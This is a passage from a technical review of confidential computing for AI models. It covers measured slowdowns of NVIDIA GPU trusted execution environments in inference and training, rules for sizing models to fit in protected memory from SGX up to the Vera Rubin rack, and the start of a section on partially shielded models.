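They then used the program to imitate a decode step for eight requests, in which a language model produces the next token for each request. The program ran 36 layers of five matrix multiplications each and one final layer, for a total of 181 launches, then copied the chosen tokens back to the processor.

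| How the program launched the step | Unprotected | Confidential | Slowdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| 181 separate launches | 2,644 µs | 6,358 µs | 2.41 times |
| One CUDA graph | 2,500 µs | 2,589 µs | 1.04 times |

Khan and colleagues estimate the added time by multiplying the number of launches by the extra cost of each:

181 × 12 µs = 2,172 µs

But the measured increase with separate launches was

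6,358 − 2,644 = 3,714 µs

The formula therefore accounts for about 2.2 of the 3.7 milliseconds, and the paper does not explain the other 1.5. The copy at the end of the step cannot be the cause, because the CUDA graph version includes the same copy and slowed by only 89 microseconds in total.

The likeliest explanation is that a launch costs more than 12 extra microseconds in a realistic step. Khan and colleagues themselves call that figure a floor, and they measured about 31 microseconds per launch when the GPU belonged to a confidential group of eight. On a B300, Verma and Drean measured 7.4 microseconds for an unprotected launch and 26 for a confidential one, an increase of 18.6. With that figure, the estimate becomes

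181 × 18.6 µs = 3,367 µs

which leaves only about 0.3 milliseconds unexplained. This is an inference from a different GPU, and nobody has measured the missing time directly.

The formula also assumes that every delay lengthens the step, but a processor can issue launches while the GPU is still busy with earlier ones. If that happened here, launch time determined the length of the step, and 6,358 microseconds for 181 launches is about 35 each, close to the 31 measured in the group of eight. The published numbers fit either a delay of about 20 microseconds that always adds to the step or a launch time of about 35 that partly overlaps with computation, and 12 is too low in both cases.

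A CUDA graph avoids most of this slowdown. The program records the sequence of kernels once, and then a single command makes the GPU replay it, so the step needs one secure launch instead of 181. The computation takes about 2,500 microseconds and confidential mode adds 89 microseconds, which gives the ratio of 1.04.

Real serving programs rarely capture a whole step in one graph. The widely used vLLM splits its graph at every attention layer, the part of the model that relates tokens to one another. Khan and colleagues report about 185 launches per step for a model with 9 billion weights. With eight requests at once, the model's throughput fell from 1,772 to 1,179 tokens per second, so each step took 2.28 milliseconds longer. The formula predicts 2.22 milliseconds, which is close, but this is one model at one load, and the formula missed 40% of the increase in the simpler test.

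### Waiting for each token

Launches explain only part of the 30 to 40% losses. After every decode step, the serving program needs the tokens the model chose so that it can prepare the next step. On an ordinary machine, it requests a copy of them and continues working during the copy. In confidential mode, the request does not return until the copy has passed through the staging buffer. The copy is tiny, but the program must wait for it, so the GPU runs out of work.

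Khan and colleagues measured this with SGLang, another common serving program, and a model with 8 billion weights. With 64 requests at once, throughput fell from 11,137 to 6,805 tokens per second, a loss of 38.9%. The GPU was busy 57% of the time, down from 74%. A different model lost only 1.7 to 2.8%, because its design already rules out preparing the next step early.

The remedy is to let a separate thread wait for the copy while the main program continues. NVIDIA's optimisations for SGLang include this change. With NVIDIA's patches, the time per token in the confidential system fell from 8.68 to 5.63 milliseconds, the same as without protection. In another test of the patched software, a 72-billion-weight model lost at most 0.6% at loads from one to 32 requests. This second result is weaker evidence for the patches, because a larger model spends longer computing each step and would have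 diluted the delay anyway.

Yin and Wang studied the same problem in vLLM on a B300, with a 27-billion-weight model and 128 requests at once:

| vLLM's scheduling | Unprotected | Confidential |
|---|---|---|
| Prepares the next step during the copy (default) | 4,522 tokens/s | 3,550 tokens/s |
| Finishes each step first | 4,153 tokens/s | 4,104 tokens/s |

The default schedule makes an unprotected system faster and a confidential one slower. With that default, confidential mode reduced throughput by 972 tokens per second. Switching it to a simpler schedule recovered 554 of those, or 57%. Most of the remaining gap arises because an unprotected system runs faster with the default schedule than with the simpler one. When both systems use the simpler schedule, their throughput differs by only about 1%.

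This small difference appears to contradict Khan and colleagues, who blame vLLM's slowdown on launches. Yin and Wang reject that explanation. Their profile attributes almost all the slowdown to small copies from the processor to the GPU, which took 44 times as long as normal. But when they changed how vLLM made those copies, performance hardly improved, so the profile may show where the program waited but not why.

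The two findings are compatible if launches can overlap with computation. With eight requests, a step in the B200 test took only 4.5 milliseconds unprotected, too short to overlap fully with 185 slow launches. With 128 requests and a larger model, each step took more than 20 milliseconds. Even at 35 microseconds each, 185 launches take only 6.5 milliseconds and could happen while the GPU is computing. Nobody has tested this explanation by varying the load on one system while counting launches.

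Yin and Wang also moved the waiting to a separate thread. With 512 requests at once, this raised the confidential system's throughput from 5,026 to 5,518 tokens per second, compared with 6,020 unprotected. The change therefore closed about half of the gap and brought the system to 92% of unprotected speed, although Yin and Wang report that it closed up to 92% of the gap. They obtained the result in a single series of runs before they had to return the hardware.

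### Traffic between GPUs

Once a model runs on several GPUs, software changes can no longer remove the whole slowdown. The slowdown is greatest with tensor parallelism, which divides the calculations of every layer among the GPUs. After each layer, the GPUs add up their partial results and share the total, an operation called an all-reduce.

Khan and colleagues tested the encrypted links between four B200 GPUs. Large transfers ran 11 to 18% slower than normal. All-reduce speed fell from 185 to 156 gigabytes per second, a loss of 16%, although their table gives it as 10%. Small messages slowed down more, taking 14.5 microseconds instead of 3.7.

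Confidential mode slows exchanges between GPUs even when their links are unencrypted. Verma and Drean found that it added 10 to 15 microseconds to each exchange on Blackwell GPUs, which encrypt their links, and 9 to 13 microseconds on Hopper GPUs, which do not. They suspect a fixed setup delay in NVIDIA's firmware. On an unprotected system, the switch between the GPUs can also speed up an all-reduce by doing the additions. Blackwell's confidential mode keeps readable data from the switch, so the GPUs have to do this work.

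The effect on a whole step depends on how long the GPUs spend waiting for one another. A rough model that combines launches and traffic is

added time = n × s + T × c × r

Here n is the number of launches, s is the extra time per launch that computation does not hide, T is the normal length of the step, c is the share of the step spent waiting for traffic, and r is the fractional increase in that waiting time. The measured fall from 185 to 156 gigabytes per second makes an all-reduce take 185/156 = 1.19 times as long, so r is 0.19. If a service spends 20% of each step waiting for traffic, the second term is 0.2 × 0.19, or about 4%. A larger batch of requests makes the first term less important because the same launches serve more tokens, but it does not affect the second term unless it changes c.

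Khan and colleagues measured the slowdown on MiniMax-M2.7, a mixture-of-experts model with 229 billion weights, using patched software. With prompts of 1,024 tokens, answers of 2,048 tokens and 32 requests at once, eight GPUs lost about 3% of their throughput and four lost 1.5%. The four-GPU system produced 94% as many tokens as the eight-GPU one, so the extra GPUs increased traffic but added little throughput.

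The loss rose to 14.4% when the answers were 256 tokens long. A model processes the whole prompt in one pass, which requires a large all-reduce, and then exchanges much less data for each token it generates. In a short answer, the time taken by the first exchange is spread over fewer tokens.

Longer prompts can increase or decrease the slowdown. In one test, which split every attention layer across two GPUs, the slowdown rose from 9% to 14.5% as prompts grew from about 4,000 to 32,000 tokens. In a test of another model, which kept each attention layer on a single GPU, it fell from 11.1% to 1.9% over the same range. The owner of a large model can therefore reduce the slowdown considerably by choosing how to divide the model across GPUs.

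### Training

Training involves more traffic between GPUs, because they combine their proposed changes to the weights as well as their intermediate results. On eight B200s, Khan and colleagues found that confidential mode lengthened a training step from 13.95 to 15.8 seconds for a model with 41 billion weights, and from 2.16 to 2.40 seconds for a mixture-of-experts model of about the same size. They summarise the slowdown as 10 to 13%. When the first model used 8-bit numbers to speed up its arithmetic, confidential mode lengthened the step by 24%, because traffic took up a larger share of the shorter step.

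Verma and Drean measured larger losses when they trained existing models further on new data:

| Model and hardware | Training all weights | Training a small added set (LoRA) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B on eight H200s | 18.0% | 32.3% |
| Llama 3.3 70B on eight B300s | 21.0% | 29.7% |

LoRA leaves the original weights fixed and trains a small number of new ones. This saves computation but not much of the coordination around each step, so the fixed delays take up a larger share of the running time. The gap between these results and the 10 to 13% on the B200 remains unexplained. The two teams used different models, training programs and GPUs, and neither repeated the other's test.

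*Characterization of GPU TEE Overheads in Distributed Data Parallel ML Training* (Lee, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports a far larger slowdown for data-parallel training, in which every GPU holds a full copy of the model and works on different examples. On four GPUs, protection made the average training step take 8.68 times as long, and a step for GPT-2-XL, a language model from 2019, took 41.6 times as long.

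Lee and colleagues obtained these figures with their own encryption programs because the drivers for confidential training on several GPUs were not yet public. The figures therefore do not describe NVIDIA's products. The programs ran on the GPUs' general computing units, whereas Blackwell GPUs have dedicated hardware for encryption. The researchers checked their programs against a real H100 in confidential mode, but they used only one GPU, so the check did not cover the traffic between GPUs that caused the slowdown.

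The study is still useful for its account of how small messages multiply the cost. The GPUs pass their results around a ring, first to add them up and then to distribute the totals. With n GPUs, each of these phases has n − 1 rounds, and in each round a GPU encrypts one message and decrypts another. If the program divides its results into k parts, each GPU performs

4 × k × (n − 1)

cryptographic operations per training step. GPT-2-XL used 142 parts, so four GPUs needed 4 × 142 × 3 = 1,704 operations each.

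Lee and colleagues then changed one setting so that the program sent fewer, larger messages. The number of transfers fell from 145 to 9, and each took 1.6 times as long to encrypt, so total encryption time fell by 90%. GPT-2-XL still took 3.03 times as long as it did without protection.

### H100 GPUs and ordinary processors

Results for the older H100 also vary. Wang, Waqas and Smith (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX*, published measurements from Mozilla in July. They rented one H100 from Google's cloud and ran two language models with and without protection:

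| Model | Unprotected | Confidential | Loss given in the paper | Share of unprotected throughput lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 1,458.65 tokens/s | 1,239.26 tokens/s | 17.7% | 15.0% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 993.80 tokens/s | 820.31 tokens/s | 21.1% | 17.5% |

The two percentages differ because the paper divides the drop in throughput by the confidential figure, whereas a drop is usually measured against the original. For Mistral-7B, the drop of 219.39 tokens per second is 17.7% of the confidential figure (1,239.26) and 15.0% of the original (1,458.65).

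Wang and colleagues also report that users waited 22 to 28% longer for the first token of an answer. This figure is a poor guide to delays in a normal service, because the test overloaded the server. Unprotected Mistral-7B generated 28.5 tokens per second for about 35 seconds per answer, or about 1,000 tokens. At 1,459 tokens per second overall, the server could finish roughly 1.5 requests per second, but 10 new ones arrived each second, so most of the wait was time in a queue. The throughput figures are more informative, because an overloaded server runs at its maximum capacity.

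In *Confidential LLM Inference*, Chrapek, Copik and colleagues (2025) found a smaller loss on an H100, between 4.4% and 7.5%. They used Llama 2 with 7 billion weights on Microsoft's cloud and a machine with an AMD processor. The reason for the difference is unknown because the Mozilla team did not record where its system spent the extra time.

The ETH Zurich study also ran the Llama model entirely on Intel processors. Here the costs have a different source, because the processor has to decrypt the weights whenever it reads them from memory. The percentages compare each TEE with a program running directly on the machine:

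| System | Loss of speed |
|---|---|
| SGX, one processor | 4.8–6.2% |
| TDX, one processor | 5.5–10.7% |
| TDX, two processors | 12.1–23.8% |

The enclave was faster than the confidential VM, partly because any virtual machine has overhead. An unprotected VM already lost 1.8 to 5.4% in speed, and TDX lost 3.0 to 7.0% relative to that VM. The TDX Figure relative to a VM is the relevant one for an owner who would have rented a VM anyway. The SGX system had enough protected memory to avoid the constant paging that slowed early enclaves.

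Overhead was higher on two processors because data has to cross an encrypted link between them, and because TDX did not follow instructions about which processor's memory to use. SGX had a similar problem, and its overhead on two processors reached 230%.

### Why the results differ so much

The slowdown varies mostly with how much computation a system does between encrypted transfers. Verma and Drean found that confidential mode on eight B300 GPUs running unpatched vLLM increased the time between tokens by 118% for a single short request and by 49% for 32 long requests at once. On a single H200, Llama lost 8% of its throughput with 8 billion weights and 1% with 70 billion. Speculative decoding, which guesses several tokens ahead and then checks them together, raised the overhead on one Blackwell GPU from 21–26% to about 70% because it requires more exchanges with the processor.

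If the processor delays every step by the same few milliseconds, a faster GPU spends a larger share of its time waiting because it finishes its own part sooner. Yin and Wang report that one workload lost about 10% on an RTX PRO 6000 and 26% on the much faster B300. Future GPUs could therefore show higher percentage losses even if the encryption gets no slower. A planned standard called TDISP would let a GPU exchange data directly with a confidential VM, with encryption in hardware and no staging buffer, but the systems in these tests did not support it.

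Some of the disagreement comes from the choice of measure. Doubling the time per token halves the throughput, so the same result can be reported as a 100% increase in time or a 50% loss of throughput. Headline figures also tend to come from favourable cases. NVIDIA advertises 98% of normal performance for a large Qwen model on the B300, but its table shows losses between 1.0% and 7.5%. The average loss over its 14 test conditions is 3.9%, or 96% of normal performance. This loss is still small and agrees reasonably well with the B200 results for patched software.

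Differences of one or two percentage points mean little in any of these studies. Khan and colleagues found that single runs of their MiniMax test varied by about two points, and they repeated only the main test five times. Yin and Wang ran most of their B300 tests once. Several teams found the much larger gap between patched and unpatched software on different GPUs and serving programs, so that result is more reliable.

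### Extra GPUs for the same load

A model owner who has to serve a fixed number of users can make up for lost throughput with more GPUs. If confidential mode removes a fraction p of each GPU's throughput, every GPU does 1 − p of its former work. A load that used to need N GPUs then needs

N / (1 − p)

which is an increase of p / (1 − p). A loss of 50% therefore doubles the number of GPUs. For Mistral-7B on the H100, p is 0.150, and the increase is 0.150/0.850, or about 17.7%. This is the figure that Wang and colleagues published as a throughput loss. Their percentages are correct answers to the question of how much hardware an owner has to add.

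The following table applies the formula to a load that needs 100 unprotected GPUs, rounded up to whole GPUs:

| Measured system | Throughput lost | GPUs to add |
|---|---|---|
| MiniMax-M2.7 on B200s, patched | 3% | 4 |
| NVIDIA's least favourable B300 result | 7.5% | 9 |
| Mistral-7B on an H100 | 15.0% | 18 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B on an H100 | 17.5% | 22 |
| 8-billion-weight model on a B200, unpatched | 38.9% | 64 |

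Chrapek and colleagues price an H100 at about $30,000, so 100 GPUs cost about $3 million and the 18 extra ones for Mistral-7B add about $540,000. These figures exclude servers, networking, space and electricity.

Energy use per token rises when software leaves the GPU idle. Khan and colleagues conclude that confidential mode does not increase energy use, because an idle GPU draws less power. In their unpatched SGLang test, power fell from 687 to 543 watts, but throughput fell by a larger proportion. Dividing power by tokens per second gives 0.062 joules per token unprotected and 0.080 in confidential mode, an increase of 29%. In the test where there was no overlap for confidential mode to remove, energy per token barely changed.

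For small workloads, a CPU can be cheaper than a GPU. Chrapek and colleagues compared cloud prices for running Llama 2 and found that a confidential H100 GPU cost up to twice as much per token as a CPU with TDX when there were few simultaneous requests. The CPU's advantage disappeared at about 128 simultaneous requests, or with longer prompts, because the GPU then had enough work to justify its price.

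Planners who rely on a lightly loaded test can underestimate how many GPUs they need. On the H100, Qwen3-30B-A3B peaked at 0.84 requests per second with 32 requests in progress when it ran in the trusted execution environment, and at 1.01 with 40 in progress when it ran unprotected. Wang and colleagues suggest initially reserving 15 to 25% more capacity, then testing with the real workload.

Adding GPUs restores total tokens per second but not the speed of each answer. If confidential mode doubles the time between tokens for a single user, a second copy of the model can serve another user but does not speed up the first user's answer. Dividing the model among more GPUs might not help either, because it adds traffic. Verma and Drean found that a large model serving one request kept 59% of its normal speed on four B300 GPUs and 46% on eight. For a service that has to answer quickly, adapting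 the software therefore helps more than buying hardware.

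## How large a model fits inside a trusted execution environment?

A model fits inside a TEE if the protected memory can hold its weights and everything else the program needs while it runs. In 2019, an SGX enclave had about 90 megabytes for this, too little for most image classifiers of the time. NVIDIA's largest protected system in late 2026 has 72 GPUs and about 20.7 terabytes of memory, enough for a model with several trillion weights. Size is still a serious limit on phones and embedded devices.

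### The sizing rule

The memory a model needs is

P × b + A + C

where P is the number of parameters, b is the number of bytes for each, A is the space for activations (the intermediate results of the current calculation) and C is the cache of earlier tokens. A language model keeps this cache so that it does not have to reprocess the whole conversation for every new token. Older image classifiers used four bytes per weight. Language models usually use two, one or half a byte.

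The weights take up the same space all day, but the cache grows with use. For every token, each layer stores two lists of numbers, so

C = 2 × layers × numbers per list × bytes per number × tokens

The 70-billion-weight version of Llama 3.3 has 80 layers and 1,024 numbers per list. At two bytes per number, one token takes up

2 × 80 × 1,024 × 2 = 327,680 bytes

If 32 users each have a conversation of 8,000 tokens, the cache needs about 84 gigabytes, on top of 140 for the weights.

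Training needs far more memory than inference. One common method uses 16 bytes per weight: two for the weight itself, two for its gradient, and four for each of three running values. A model with 70 billion weights then needs 1.12 terabytes, before counting activations. Verma and Drean's training run was therefore well within the limit, since it used eight B300s with about 2.3 terabytes between them.

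### The 128-megabyte enclave

The first generation of SGX reserved 128 megabytes of a machine's memory. About 90 were available to programs, and the encryption engine's own records filled the rest. Lee, Lin and colleagues, in *Occlumency*, measured in 2019 what this meant for neural networks. One of their examples was VGG-16, a widely used image classifier:

| Use of memory in VGG-16 | Megabytes |
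|---|---|
| Weights | 540 |
| Rearranged inputs for convolutions | 327 |
| Outputs of the layers | 61 |
| Other | 6 |
| Total | 934 |

The second row is large because turning a convolution into a matrix multiplication means copying each input value once for every filter position that uses it, or nine times for a 3 × 3 filter. The input to VGG-16's second layer is 64 grids of 224 × 224 four-byte values, which take up 12.8 megabytes. Nine copies take up 115.6 megabytes, so this layer alone would have overfilled the enclave even without its weights.

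### Why paging was slow

On Linux, an enclave could exceed its limit through paging, which moves 4-kilobyte pages between protected and ordinary memory. On Windows, SGX did not support paging, so a model over the limit could not run at all. Each time the program needed a page that was not in protected memory, the machine went through these steps:

1. The processor interrupted the enclave and reported a page fault to the operating system.
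2. To make room, the operating system chose a page that the enclave had not used recently. The processor encrypted that page, and the encrypted copy went to ordinary memory.
3. The processor brought in the page the program needed, decrypted it and checked that nobody had changed it.
4. The enclave repeated the interrupted instruction.

A neural network uses its memory in an order that makes paging especially slow. Suppose the enclave has room for three pages and the weights fill four. The program uses pages 1, 2 and 3, and then needs page 4, so the operating system removes page 1, the least recently used. For the next input, the program needs page 1 again, and loading it removes page 2 just before the program needs page 2. From then on, every access causes a fault that one more page of protected memory would have prevented.

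VGG-16's weights fill about 132,000 pages, and the enclave had room for about 22,000. In the worst case, the processor had to decrypt all 132,000 pages of weights for every image and encrypt about the same number to move them out of the enclave. The host operator could also see from each page fault which page the enclave was using.

Lee and colleagues tested eight image models on a desktop processor and found that they ran 6.4 times slower inside the enclave than outside it. Paging caused part of the slowdown. The rest came from encrypting and decrypting protected memory, which slows even a program that fits in that memory.

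### What Occlumency achieved

Occlumency, the system Lee and colleagues built, avoids paging in three ways. It leaves the weights in ordinary memory and copies each layer into the enclave shortly before the program needs it, checking the copy against a stored fingerprint. It deletes a layer's output as soon as no later layer needs it. It also splits large convolutions into parts, using the fact that a matrix product is a sum of smaller products:

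[I₁ I₂] × [K₁ K₂]ᵀ = I₁K₁ + I₂K₂

The program can prepare I₁, multiply it by K₁, and then reuse the same memory for I₂. Occlumency doubles the number of parts until each needs less than 32 megabytes. For VGG-16's second layer, it uses four parts, because two would need 57.8 megabytes each and four need 28.9 megabytes each.

These changes made the models 3.6 times faster on average than with paging. They still took 72% longer to run than outside the enclave, ranging from 22% longer for a small model to 113%. An unprotected GPU of the time was about 18 to 125 times faster than Occlumency, depending on the model.

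Occlumency protects the user's images and the results, but it does not prevent model extraction. It assumes that the model is public and keeps the weights unencrypted in ordinary memory, where the host operator can copy them. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that an owner who wants to keep the weights secret would have to load the whole model into the enclave and accept the paging. The savings on layer outputs and convolutions would still help, but VGG-16's weights alone are six times the size of the usable memory.

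### How the limit grew

The memory limit for SGX enclaves rose far more than Lee and colleagues expected. They thought it might reach 256 megabytes but not much more, because the rest of the server cannot use memory reserved for enclaves. Chrapek and colleagues have since run Llama 2 with 7 billion weights in SGX. At two bytes each, those weights would take 14 gigabytes, more than 100 times the original reserve.

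To gain the extra capacity, later versions of SGX replaced randomised encryption, whose records had taken up part of the 128 megabytes, with deterministic encryption, which is less secure.

Confidential VMs removed the special memory region. The hypervisor can give a protected VM as much of the server's ordinary memory as any other VM, so the limit is the server's total memory. CPU speed then became the main obstacle for large models, and the relevant size limit became the memory of a protected GPU.

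An H100 GPU has 80 gigabytes of memory. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* reports that a B200 has 183 gigabytes of usable memory, with or without confidential mode. In confidential mode, the driver reserves 700 megabytes of this for its own data, whatever the size of the model. Those 700 megabytes could otherwise hold about 2,100 tokens of key-value cache for Llama 3.3. A B300 has 288 gigabytes, according to Supermicro's *Secure AI*.

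The table shows the largest model whose weights alone would fit, but a real service needs some of that space for activations and the cache. The GPU figures are nominal capacities, except those for the B200.

| Protected hardware | Memory | Weights at two bytes each | Weights at one byte each |
|---|---|---|---|
| First-generation SGX | 90 MB | 45 million | 90 million |
| One H100 | 80 GB | 40 billion | 80 billion |
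| One B200 | 183 GB | 91 billion | 183 billion |
| Eight H100s | 640 GB | 320 billion | 640 billion |
| Eight B200s | 1.46 TB | 732 billion | 1.46 trillion |
| Eight B300s | 2.30 TB | 1.15 trillion | 2.30 trillion |
| Vera Rubin NVL72 rack | 20.7 TB | 10.4 trillion | 20.7 trillion |

A model that exceeds the GPU's memory can still run by paging, as in SGX. Nertney and Mandakolathur describe how NVIDIA's software automatically encrypts pages and moves them between the GPU and the confidential VM. Paging again causes severe delays. A model with 120 billion weights at two bytes each needs 240 gigabytes, 57 gigabytes more than a B200 has. If the excess crosses the link at the measured rate of about 10 gigabytes per second, each decode step takes at least 5.7 seconds longer. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* therefore advises owners to keep all the weights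 and the cache on the GPU.

### Two worked cases

A model with 70 billion weights at two bytes each needs 140 gigabytes, more than the 80 gigabytes on one H100. Two H100s would be enough, but Nertney and Mandakolathur list only two protected arrangements for Hopper GPUs, a single GPU or all eight in a server, so an owner who needs two has to use eight. Storing the weights at one byte each would reduce them to 70 gigabytes, which would fit on one H100 with 10 gigabytes left for everything else.

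On a single B200, the two-byte version leaves

183 − 0.7 − 140 = 42.3 gigabytes

If the model has Llama 3.3's dimensions, this is enough for a cache of about 129,000 tokens, or 16 conversations of 8,000 tokens each, minus some space for activations. A service with more users than that needs a second GPU, even though the weights fit on one.

The second case is Qwen3.5-397B, a mixture-of-experts model with 397 billion weights. It uses only about 17 billion of them for any one token, but the next token may need different ones, so all 397 billion have to be in memory. The number of GPUs for the weights alone is the total size divided by the memory of one GPU, rounded up:

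| Bytes per weight | Size of the weights | H100s | B200s | B300s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 794 GB | 10 | 5 | 3 |
| 1 | 397 GB | 5 | 3 | 2 |
| ½ | 199 GB | 3 | 2 | 1 |

At two bytes per weight, the model does not fit in any protected group of H100s, because the largest group, of eight, has only 640 gigabytes. At one byte, three B200s hold the weights and leave about 150 gigabytes for the cache. An owner would probably use four, because serving programs often need to divide a layer into equal parts, and most models' dimensions divide more easily by four than by three.

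Both published tests of this model in confidential mode used one byte per weight and servers with eight GPUs. NVIDIA ran it on B300s. The B200 benchmark divided the experts among all eight GPUs but gave each GPU its own copy of the attention layers. These copies reduce traffic between GPUs but raise the total memory needed above 397 gigabytes.

### The largest protected group in late 2026

Until 2026, the largest protected group was one server with eight Hopper or Blackwell GPUs.

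NVIDIA's Vera Rubin NVL72 raises the number of GPUs in one trusted execution environment to 72. NVIDIA describes the rack's Rubin GPUs, its 36 Vera processors and the connections between them as a single security domain. In a briefing reported in CRN Asia's *Nvidia touts new storage platform, confidential computing for Vera Rubin NVL72*, the company called it the "first rack-scale Trusted Execution Environment". Blackwell was already available in racks of 72 GPUs, so the new feature is protection across the whole rack.

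The rack's GPUs have 20.7 terabytes of memory, according to AgentWiki's entry *NVIDIA Vera Rubin*, which cites NVIDIA. The 36 CPUs add 54 terabytes, which matches CRN Asia's figure of 1.5 terabytes each. A model with 3 trillion weights at one byte each would not fit in the memory of eight B300s but would fill only about a seventh of the rack's GPU memory.

These figures come from NVIDIA and from outlets that report its announcements. The company said three times in the first half of 2026 that the system was in production, and GamesBeat's *Nvidia Vera Rubin ramps into full production for fall launch* put the launch in the autumn. By early December, NVIDIA listed Rubin among the platforms that support confidential computing. The independent tests described earlier used at most eight GPUs together, so the evidence that a protected rack works as advertised is much weaker than the evidence for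 a protected server.

In August 2025, Nertney and Mandakolathur described protected groups of up to eight Blackwell GPUs, but NVIDIA's software then supported only one B200 at a time. A user later confirmed in the NVIDIA forum thread *How does Blackwell support high performace NVLink encryption?* that eight worked with a 590-series driver. Support for Rubin may lag in the same way, so an owner who plans to use a whole Rubin rack should check which group sizes the current driver supports.

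VentureBeat reports that the rack encrypts every bus, including the connections between GPUs, but this does not show whether it also encrypts GPU memory.

On 21 October 2026, NVIDIA announced Confidential Bare Metal, which lets developers of frontier models run them on dedicated servers in other companies' datacenters, according to Sina's *英伟达扩展机密计算服务，新增裸金属部署选项保护AI模型与数据* (2026). The developer operates and verifies the whole machine instead of renting a VM on it, and the datacenter's owner stays outside the trusted boundary. This removes the provider's hypervisor but does not by itself add GPU memory.

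### Does protection span servers?

The GPUs and processors in a Vera Rubin rack sit in many separate trays but share one protected network, so the rack forms a single protected domain. NVIDIA does not describe a larger one, so a big datacenter contains many domains. NVIDIA is helping to build a datacenter with 27,500 Rubin GPUs, which would have about 382 domains if it consists entirely of NVL72 racks.

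An owner can still spread a model across several domains. The software in each one checks the others' attestation reports and encrypts everything it sends them. Data moves between domains more slowly than on an unprotected cluster, where a network card can read a GPU's memory directly using a feature called GPUDirect RDMA. Confidential mode blocks this feature on the B200, according to *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, so data has to go from one GPU to its host processor, across the network to the other host processor, and then to the other GPU, passing through encrypted staging buffers at both ends.

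Whether this matters depends on how much data the servers exchange. Suppose the first server runs the first half of a model's layers and the second server runs the rest. At the boundary, a model of Llama 3.3's size passes on 8,192 numbers for each token. For 64 requests at two bytes per number, this is

64 × 8,192 × 2 = 1,048,576 bytes

or about one megabyte per step. The benchmark measured 7.2 gigabytes per second for transfers of this size, so the two passages between GPU and processor would take about 0.3 milliseconds. The network adds its own delay, but a large model's step often takes 20 milliseconds or more, so splitting a model this way looks feasible.

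Large services commonly use one server to process prompts and another to write the answers. This arrangement is much harder to support because the first server has to hand over the whole cache. For a prompt of 8,000 tokens, the cache is 2.6 gigabytes, and the same two passages would take about half a second. The benchmark paper identifies this problem but does not test it, so both estimates are based on its measurements within one server.

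### Why the boundary has to cover every device

Any device that handles unencrypted weights must be inside the trusted boundary. This includes the processor that decrypts the weights and every GPU that computes with them, along with the GPU's memory. Disks and network cards can stay outside because they only store or carry encrypted data. An unprotected accelerator could also store encrypted weights, but it could not use them without the key.

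Encryption also determines whether the switches between GPUs have to be inside the trusted execution environment. Data passes through Hopper's switches unencrypted, so NVIDIA includes the switches' configuration in the attestation. Blackwell encrypts this traffic, so a compromised switch could not read the data.

How much a single unprotected GPU would reveal depends on how the owner has divided the model. Take the 397-billion-weight model on eight GPUs:

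- If every layer is split eight ways, the unprotected GPU holds an eighth of each layer, or about 50 billion exact weights.
- If each GPU runs a different set of layers, it holds those layers complete, and anyone who can read its memory also sees their inputs and outputs.
- If each GPU has its own copy of the attention layers, as in the B200 benchmark, it reveals all of them and an eighth of the experts.
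- If each GPU holds a copy of a smaller model, it reveals everything.

*CloakLM* argues that one machine without a TEE, or one accelerator of another type, is enough to break the protection of a whole system. The paper cites an earlier attack, TunnelS, in which a host that took no part in serving the model used modified drivers to copy GPU memory at high speed while the PCIe link was idle. The model kept running normally.

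An owner with both old and new hardware therefore cannot combine all of it to hold one large secret model. The sizing rule applies only to devices that support protection together, and the owner should release the key only after every one of those devices has passed attestation.

### Phones and embedded devices

Phones usually rely on TrustZone, where protected memory is still scarce. *Confidential Deep Learning* (VanNostrand, Kyriazis and colleagues, 2019) examined OP-TEE, an operating system for TrustZone's secure world. OP-TEE's builders fix the amount of secure memory in advance, and each trusted program could use about 7 megabytes. *NNSplitter* (Zhou, Luo and colleagues, 2023) gives a figure of about 10 megabytes. Newer phones may allow more.

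VanNostrand and colleagues compare the limit with MobileNet-v2, a classifier designed for phones, which they say needs 630 megabytes. The gap could be smaller than this comparison suggests, because Lee and colleagues list the model's weights at only 13.8 megabytes, at four bytes per weight. Most of the 630 must therefore be working memory and software overhead. At one byte each, the weights would take up about 3.5 megabytes and fit in the secure world, and a carefully written program could perhaps run the whole model there. ResNet-101, a larger classifier, has 174 megabytes of weights and would not fit even at half a byte each.

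A model too large for secure memory can still run in pieces. VanNostrand and colleagues propose storing each layer in its own encrypted file. The trusted program decrypts one layer in secure memory, runs it, deletes its weights and moves on to the next. Unlike Occlumency, this method never leaves readable weights in ordinary memory.

A single layer may also be too large to fit. A layer that connects n neurons to n others has n² weights. With 4,096 neurons and four bytes per weight, that is 67 megabytes. The program can instead load the weights for s neurons at a time, which is s × n weights. With s = 256, each piece needs 4.2 megabytes, and the layer runs in 16 pieces.

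In principle, this removes the limit on the number of weights, but the device has to decrypt the entire model for every input and loses the speed of one large matrix multiplication. TrustZone's secure memory could also be made larger, but VanNostrand and colleagues expected this to require difficult changes to both of the phone's operating systems. Many designs for phones therefore keep only part of the model in the secure world.

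## Can only part of a model be protected?

Partial shielding runs some of a model's layers or weights in a TEE and leaves the rest on ordinary hardware. This makes a protected model run much faster where the TEE is small or slow. But researchers have broken most published designs, usually because the exposed part helps an attacker rebuild the hidden part. The most convincing design keeps inside the TEE every weight that private training produced, which is practical only when the model builds on a public one.

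### Why leave part of a model outside?

Most of these designs are meant for phones, PCs and other devices that belong to the customer, who is then the host operator and can read everything outside the TEE. Such devices rarely have a GPU with confidential computing, such as the H100. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *TEESlice*, put the H100's price at more than 15 times that of the GeForce RTX 4090, a fast consumer GPU without a TEE.

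Running the whole model in a CPU enclave is slow, even if the model fits into the protected memory. Li and colleagues found that, on a desktop computer with SGX, the image classifier ResNet-18 processed 7.7 images per second in the enclave and 289 on an unprotected GPU. They regard 30 images per second as the minimum for a real-time service.

Partial shielding exploits the fact that most of a network's computation is matrix multiplication. Other steps, such as activation functions, took only about 1.5% of the computation in one test of the classifier VGG-16. A TEE can run those steps itself if it can safely send the multiplications to the GPU.

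### Selected layers

The simplest approach is to put a few complete layers in the TEE. *DarkneTZ* (Mo, Shamsabadi and colleagues, 2020) used TrustZone to protect the last layers of a network. According to Li and colleagues, those layers were chosen because experiments showed that they reveal which examples were in the training data. They may not be the most important layers to protect against model extraction.

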